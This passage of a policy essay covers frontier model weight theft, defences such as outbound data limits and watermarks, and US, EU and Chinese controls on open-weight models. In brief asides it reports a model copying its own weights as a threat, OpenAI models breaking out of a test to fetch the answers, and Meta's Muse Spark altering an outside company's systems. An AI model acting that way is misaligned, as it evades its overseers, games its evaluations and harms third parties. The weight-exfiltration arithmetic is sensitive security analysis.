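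None of these cases is publicly known to have involved the theft of a frontier model's weights, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025. But public records are a poor guide to the most capable attackers. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

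### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets in one respect, which is their size. A spy can memorise a password or photograph a design, but a frontier model can take up a terabyte or more. A developer can therefore limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights, so that a thief working over the network needs a long time to get a full copy out:

**time to copy the weights = size of the files ÷ rate at which data can leave**

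One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so sending it at one megabit (a million bits) a second takes eight million seconds, or about 93 days. In that time the developer has many chances to notice that something is wrong.

A thief can shorten the wait by compressing the files first. Compressed to a sixteenth of its size, the same terabyte would take about 6 days to send, and compressed to a hundredth, about 22 hours. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) argues that such figures are realistic. Companies compress models to make them run faster and need the result to work immediately, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. That costs far less than training a new model.

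Brown and colleagues give good evidence for moderate compression of a small model, but much weaker evidence for anything beyond that. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they call 16-fold compression, though those figures give about 14-fold. After repair, the model scored 54.9% on a standard test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. At about 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4%.

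A model with 7 billion weights did worse, dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly 11-fold compression, though it had only a twentieth as much training to repair the damage. The claim of 100-fold compression rests mainly on a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers measured how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, but didn't test how well the compressed model worked. Developers also often store models in compressed form, so a thief gains less by compressing them further. If a company keeps its weights at 4 bits each, compressing them to 1 bit makes the files only four times smaller.

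A busy service can't run on a total of one megabit a second. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users, each receiving about ten pages of text. That adds up to three terabytes a day, so a thief who could use the whole connection could send one terabyte in eight hours. The developer has to make sure that everything leaving the servers looks like an answer to a customer, so that a thief has to hide pieces of the model in ordinary-looking answers and collect them through fake accounts.

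The paper estimates how long this would take for a model the size that people believe GPT-4 to be, or 3.6 terabytes. It assumes that the thief already controls the server, runs 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data each account receives. These assumptions give the following times:

| What each account receives daily | Full-size weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | About 16 years | 6 months |
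| Text and an image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and half an hour of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and half an hour of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output a service sends its customers matters even more than compression. A developer could therefore gain a lot by generating images, speech and video on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send out only text.

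Several of the assumptions favour the thief. The largest network of fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation report had a little over 20,000 accounts at once, a tenth of the number assumed here. The paper also assumes that the developer has only a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day. At that rate, a thief who needed six months would escape detection 83% of the time, compared with 15% if the daily chance were 1%. Slowing a theft and monitoring more closely therefore each make the other more effective.

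Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that change the weights themselves. One used extra training to make a model harder to compress, but only by 3–10%. Another kept rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer of a small model, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

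The researchers preferred the third defence, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after further training. They didn't test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it. A mark can't prevent a theft, but it can show which data centre the copy came from, and it may deter a government that wants to be able to deny involvement. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model carried such a mark.

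RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The limits don't stop someone from walking out with a copy, since a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, so they need to be paired with controls on who can enter the room and what they can carry.

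### How much security is enough

Leading developers have mostly stated their security goals. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, including early limits on outgoing data. The company said at the time that this security was aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended security close to RAND's SL2 for models that could significantly help people make mass-casualty weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology to offline computers and begun blocking outside connections unless staff approved them. The Hacktron break-in came a year later, so a company's description of its defences can't replace testing by outsiders.

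In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy for handling catastrophic risks. It had previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier promises make sense only if other companies match them, because it would otherwise fall behind less careful rivals. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and RAND's SL4 is among the recommendations.

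In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the requirement to protect against insiders but objects to the split. He argues that if Anthropic believes the industry needs SL4 to keep people safe, it must also believe that anything less is insufficient. Anthropic's point about competition explains why a company might settle for less security, but a stolen model would be just as dangerous.

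The case against aiming straight for SL5, the highest security level, is partly practical. RAND said in 2024 that reaching it was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Companies would have to redesign data centres and develop equipment that doesn't yet exist, and some of that work could take years. They would also have to restrict their own researchers, who need to run and modify models every day. The measures that would most reduce productivity were among the most controversial with RAND's experts.

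Lower levels still protect against most potential thieves. SL3 is meant to stop all criminals, extremists and dishonest employees, who far outnumber top-priority state operations. It would also keep weights from terrorist groups, which are among the attackers most feared by people worried about mass deaths. But a state could still steal the weights and then lose them, as the US lost EternalBlue, so SL3 protects less against terrorists than it seems to.

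AI is also changing which attackers a given defence can stop. RAND based its estimates on what each class of attacker could do in 2024, and warned that some attacks might become substantially more or less feasible. Three people at a startup have since used Claude to get round a defence that had blocked them the day before. If a criminal gang with a good model can do what once took a state agency, a company has to adopt some of the SL4 measures to stay at SL3. A developer that met the SL3 checklist in 2024 and has changed nothing since may no longer be safe from the attackers it planned for.

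Because the hardest measures have long lead times, there is reason to start them early even if today's models need only SL3. If a developer expects to have a model in 2028 that a state would make a top priority to steal, and the building work takes three years, the developer is already late. RAND generally advises companies to master one level before paying for the next, but makes an exception for companies that will need to move up several levels within a few years. Those companies may have to start the slow projects while still improving basic security.

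RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that weights should be kept encrypted even while a chip is using them. Someone who broke into the server would then find only scrambled data. The technology wasn't ready for large-scale use in mid-2024, but the experts thought it feasible in the near term. It could provide some of the benefit of the higher security levels and would hinder research less than keeping most researchers away from the weights.

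### What a thief would gain

A company that wants a cheap imitation of Claude or GPT has little reason to break into a data centre. It can collect answers through fake accounts, as Anthropic accuses several companies of doing, or start from an open-weight model that is only months behind. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that stolen weights would also be hard to make money from. A thief who offered the model to the public would compete with the developer, which has more chips and lower costs. Another government might pay more than $100 million for a copy, but probably not if it could download something almost as good.

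If a model is already on sale, the time until a downloadable model matches it roughly limits how long a thief can stay ahead of people who wait. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in the UK's hacking tests about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. Someone who stole Mythos 5 on its release would have had about that long before anyone could download a model as good at hacking. That lead could be very valuable to an intelligence service with particular targets, but would be worth much less to a company that planned to sell the model for years.

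An unreleased model is a more attractive target, because no outsider can distil it and the lead may be longer. Banerjee thinks the greatest prize would be a model that speeds up AI research. In his example, a country steals a model that makes research five times as fast and, by keeping up that pace for six months, does two and a half years' worth of work. The country would also need enough chips to run the model and test its ideas, so the gain would probably be smaller. Faster AI research is also the motive for the theft in *AI 2027*.

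A third motive is to use a model without safeguards, perhaps to help make a weapon. The theft gives the thief something that is not available any other way, unless open-weight models can already do the same job. In that case, guarding the closed model doesn't protect anyone from that particular use.

Some thieves might want to publish the weights. Banerjee thinks that a state would probably avoid this, because the developer could recognise its model and the diplomatic damage would be serious. An activist who believes that AI should belong to everyone might risk prison to publish them. One such person could do more to spread a dangerous model than a state that steals it and keeps it secret. Banerjee also mentions that a model could copy its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control, a threat that no earlier security plan had to consider. According to Fortune, OpenAI's models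 have already broken out of a test to reach Hugging Face, though what they took was the answers to the test.

Rivals may want a developer's methods more than its weights, since the weights reveal a model's structure but little about how to train a better one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods. It cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years' worth of improvements could train an equivalent model with about an eighth of the computing.

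Methods are also much harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain them, and limits on outgoing data are little help because an important idea may fit in a sentence. They mainly recommend dividing the work so that few people know the whole method. The two lowest of their five security levels cost little, and the third is probably within reach of an ordinary company. The top two could require government-style vetting, sealed workspaces, and restrictions on researchers' travel and conversations. The known cases suggest that protecting methods already matters, because Ding, the Hacktron researchers and the 2023 intruder at OpenAI all gained access to technical secrets but, as far as anyone has disclosed, not to weights.

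## What governments have tried and could enforce

A developer can publish its own model's weights unless a government stops it. By late 2026 the US government had decided not to require permission. The European Union (EU) had placed extra duties on the largest open-weight models without forbidding them, and China had begun making companies register some releases.

### Monitoring, then promotion

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered a review of open-weight AI models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, completed it in July 2024 and advised against restrictions. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models then available or to rule out restricting later ones. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. This plan is weak because evidence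 of a model's risks often emerges after its release, when the weights are already in circulation.

California's legislature went further that summer with SB 1047, a bill covering models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths, including those caused by copies that other people had cheaply fine-tuned. Open-weight developers would have found this duty hardest to meet, because they can't control what others do with their models. Developers also would have needed the ability to shut a model down, but the final text limited this to copies they controlled.

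Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, including how they secure unreleased weights, and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't stop them from publishing weights.

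In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration put some model weights under export control for the first time. The rule covered only closed models, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that this left most open-source development untouched. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, treats open models as strategically valuable because companies and researchers around the world may adopt them as standards. The plan lets developers decide whether to release their models openly, and promises startups and academics better access to computing power.

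### The EU's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It normally requires a developer to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on its model. A developer is exempt if it publishes the weights and basic information about the model under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines deny this exemption to developers that charge for the model or forbid commercial use. Exempt developers must still have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

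The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights.

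The threshold is becoming less useful as training takes less compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 probably falls below it, for example, though it is clearly better than the original GPT-4. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it first has to notice that the model is dangerous.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though a recall wouldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new developer only if the changes use more than about a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so a person who posts an "uncensored" copy of a large model would normally have none of these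 duties.

### A voluntary review that leaves out open models

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. The order requires no tests in biology. It also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for publishing or distributing a model.

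The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. The administration made that distinction in the detailed framework, which it has kept private. People briefed at the White House on 4 August told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models and does not restrict open models once they are released. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials also told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

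Excluding open-weight developers is hard to justify on safety grounds, since they are the ones who can't fix or withdraw a model after launch. One practical explanation is that a voluntary scheme depends on developers wanting the US government's goodwill, so it has little influence over Chinese companies. Joseph Hoefer, of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for models like Kimi K3. But the need for goodwill doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open-weight developers such as Nvidia and Meta.

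### The export directive of June 2026

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

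An Amazon researcher had told officials, through the company's chief executive, about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Anthropic said the same technique affected models that had been on the market for months.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lawfare describes the directive as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

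The department removed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let a list of trusted companies and government agencies use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. It lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June, after reviewing the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

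The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries but applied it to foreigners of almost every kind. US law can treat revealing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but someone who asks Claude a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights.

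The department could argue that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Its own rules make that argument difficult. Under them, giving a foreign national in the US a finished program does not count as an export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it.

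### Threats against Chinese models

The US government has threatened Chinese open-weight developers repeatedly but has done little to restrict their models. During 2025 officials considered four measures, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which names organisations that others can't supply with American technology without a licence
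- issuing an official warning about the companies' models
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach
- using powers over supply chains to target the models

Officials who opposed regulation blocked all four. In June 2026 a panel from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

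Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July revived the debate. The White House's science adviser accused the company of distilling American models, and the Treasury secretary said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some listings seemed certain. But Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

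Adding Moonshot to the Entity List might deter American companies from using its models, but the legal effect on downloads is unclear. The list restricts what others can supply to a listed company, and downloading weights that Moonshot has already published doesn't supply it with anything.

In November the administration was considering a milder step, requiring American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said it runs its few Chinese models only through approved US providers, which keep its data separate. It was unclear whether the idea of mandatory disclosure had much support or would become a formal rule. Disclosure would put pressure on well-known brands but wouldn't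 make any model harder to download.

The Republican chairs of two House committees have applied similar pressure by writing to Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models. Reuters found that a federal government website also relied on a Chinese model, made by Alibaba, to search proposed regulations.

### China's own controls

Until 2026 the Chinese government mostly encouraged open release. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for cross-border open-source communities. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in *Two Loops* (2026) that China had gone "all in" on open-source AI.

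Chinese officials began to reconsider in June 2026. The commerce ministry discussed limits on open and closed models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, saw the talks as a sign of Beijing's growing concern about what Chinese models could do in cyberattacks.

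On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted, and that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

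The American directive cut off foreigners' access to a hosted service. China's draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through an API, but would control the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China's approach makes more sense for preventing misuse, because the host of a service can still block users. It also protects the companies' income from foreign customers.

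EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the catalogue is still a draft, but that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October. A social media account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

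The new system hasn't kept powerful hacking models off the internet, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

| Measure | What happened | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, July 2024 | The agency advised monitoring | None |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The governor vetoed it | None |
| US export rule on weights, January 2025 | The next administration announced its withdrawal in May | None; it excluded published weights |
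| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Lighter duties for most open models, full duties for those with systemic risk |
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | In force, but review is voluntary | The review reportedly leaves open models out |
| US export directive, 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department lifted it by 30 June | None; it covered two closed models |
| Entity List designation of DeepSeek | A panel approved it, but the administration held off | None so far |
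| US disclosure rule for Chinese models | Officials were discussing it in November 2026 | None so far |
| China's registration requirement | In force since 16 October 2026 | Companies must register some releases |
| China's revised export catalogue | Draft | Would control overseas deployment of models with restricted technology |

### Why export law misses published weights

Export law applies when someone sends technology abroad or reveals it to a foreigner. Sharing weights fits this description better than sharing a hosted model's answers does. According to Harvard Law Review, access to the weights themselves is probably enough to count as a release of technology. Governments could therefore use the law against an employee who secretly sends a closed model's weights to a foreign company.

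But US export rules exempt software that anyone can freely obtain, partly to protect freedom of speech. A developer that might need a licence to send its weights to a customer in Beijing can therefore avoid the rules by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Sanctions law has a similar exemption for "informational materials".

The government could try to narrow the exemption, as it has done for guns. Since 2020, the export rules have covered certain files that let a machine make a firearm, even after someone posts them online. A similar rule for weights would probably face a free-speech challenge, and it would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights from China.

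Just Security raises the more basic objection that exporters would have to check who their customers are, and a model that people can download only after such a check is no longer open. Export controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Where a government can still act

Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points. Governments can act most effectively before publication, while the developer holds every copy. The US could require a review from Meta or Nvidia, but most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, over which Beijing has far more power.

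Foreign governments can sometimes test a Chinese model before its weights are released. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The institutes could warn people about the model but had no power to delay its release.

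After publication, a government can order websites to remove the files. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to comply with a US order. This would stop many casual users, but Alibaba runs a similar site in China, and people can pass copies around on file-sharing networks, as they did with LLaMA.

Cloud providers matter most for the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run one. A US rule that took effect on 16 November requires some overseas data centres to identify their end users. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that it applies to centres serving companies in countries including China, Russia and Iran. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely, but similar checks could help investigators find out who was running a banned model. But a provider may know a customer's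 name without knowing which model is on the rented machines, and checking would mean inspecting private data.

A ban on a model would be easiest to enforce against ordinary businesses, which are the least likely users to plan an attack. Even then, the ban would have to define which altered versions of the model it covered. Cursor's maker, for example, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so a rule that named only Kimi might not apply to Composer 2.

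### Would a ban on dangerous models work?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants compulsory reviews for both open and closed models, with a ban on any that fail. He calls a ban on all open models "a terrible idea" in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026).

One of MacCarthy's examples is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from the tests just because everyone will be able to download it.

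Critics object that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards it had when it passed. MacCarthy answers that fine-tuning or distillation can also remove a closed model's safeguards. This answer is weak because a closed model's developer controls the fine-tuning and can close a suspicious account. He could instead argue that reviewers can remove the refusals themselves and judge the model in that state, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

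The objection to the ban itself is that it would be hard to enforce. MacCarthy quotes Tony Peng, who reports on AI, as saying that published weights spread around the world "in minutes", so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* also describes a ban on downloadable models as nearly impossible to enforce.

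MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He argues that many countries have banned guns anyway and become safer, and that governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images without expecting perfect compliance. He thinks a ban would push dangerous models into the same parts of the internet as stolen credit cards, where most people never go.

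Guns are a poor comparison for model weights because someone has to manufacture each gun and get it to its user, while weights cost almost nothing to copy. Illegal images are a closer match. Copies keep circulating, but the law makes them risky to host and gives the police grounds to act. Removing some copies of an image does some good even if others survive, but if a model could help cause mass deaths, one surviving copy in the wrong hands may be enough for that to happen.

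How much a ban would achieve depends on who evades it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 ill-intentioned people would use a dangerous open model and a ban stops 95% of them. If each user has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the yearly risk falls from 63% to 5%. But if almost all the danger comes from ten skilled people, and all ten find a copy anyway, the risk falls only from 1.1% to 1.0%. A ban would therefore be much more useful against a model that makes unskilled people dangerous than against one that mainly helps experts.

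The ban would also deprive defenders of useful models. Uren opposes banning foreign open-weight models because American companies can run them cheaply on their own hardware and use them for security work, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. MacCarthy's narrower ban would still allow most of these models. But a model that fails a review because it is too good at hacking may be the one that security teams most want, so the government would need a way to give them access to it.

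MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach companies, customers and data centres abroad, and he sees cooperation with China as the solution. He points out that the US and China already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. He also thinks the US would have more leverage if it required any model to pass a safety review before being sold in the American market.

MacCarthy hoped that AI safety talks between the American and Chinese governments, due to begin in September, would be a start. China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington that month, but over the next two months each government kept drafting its own controls. Cooperation could achieve more than an American ban, because China can stop one of its developers before anyone outside the company has the weights.
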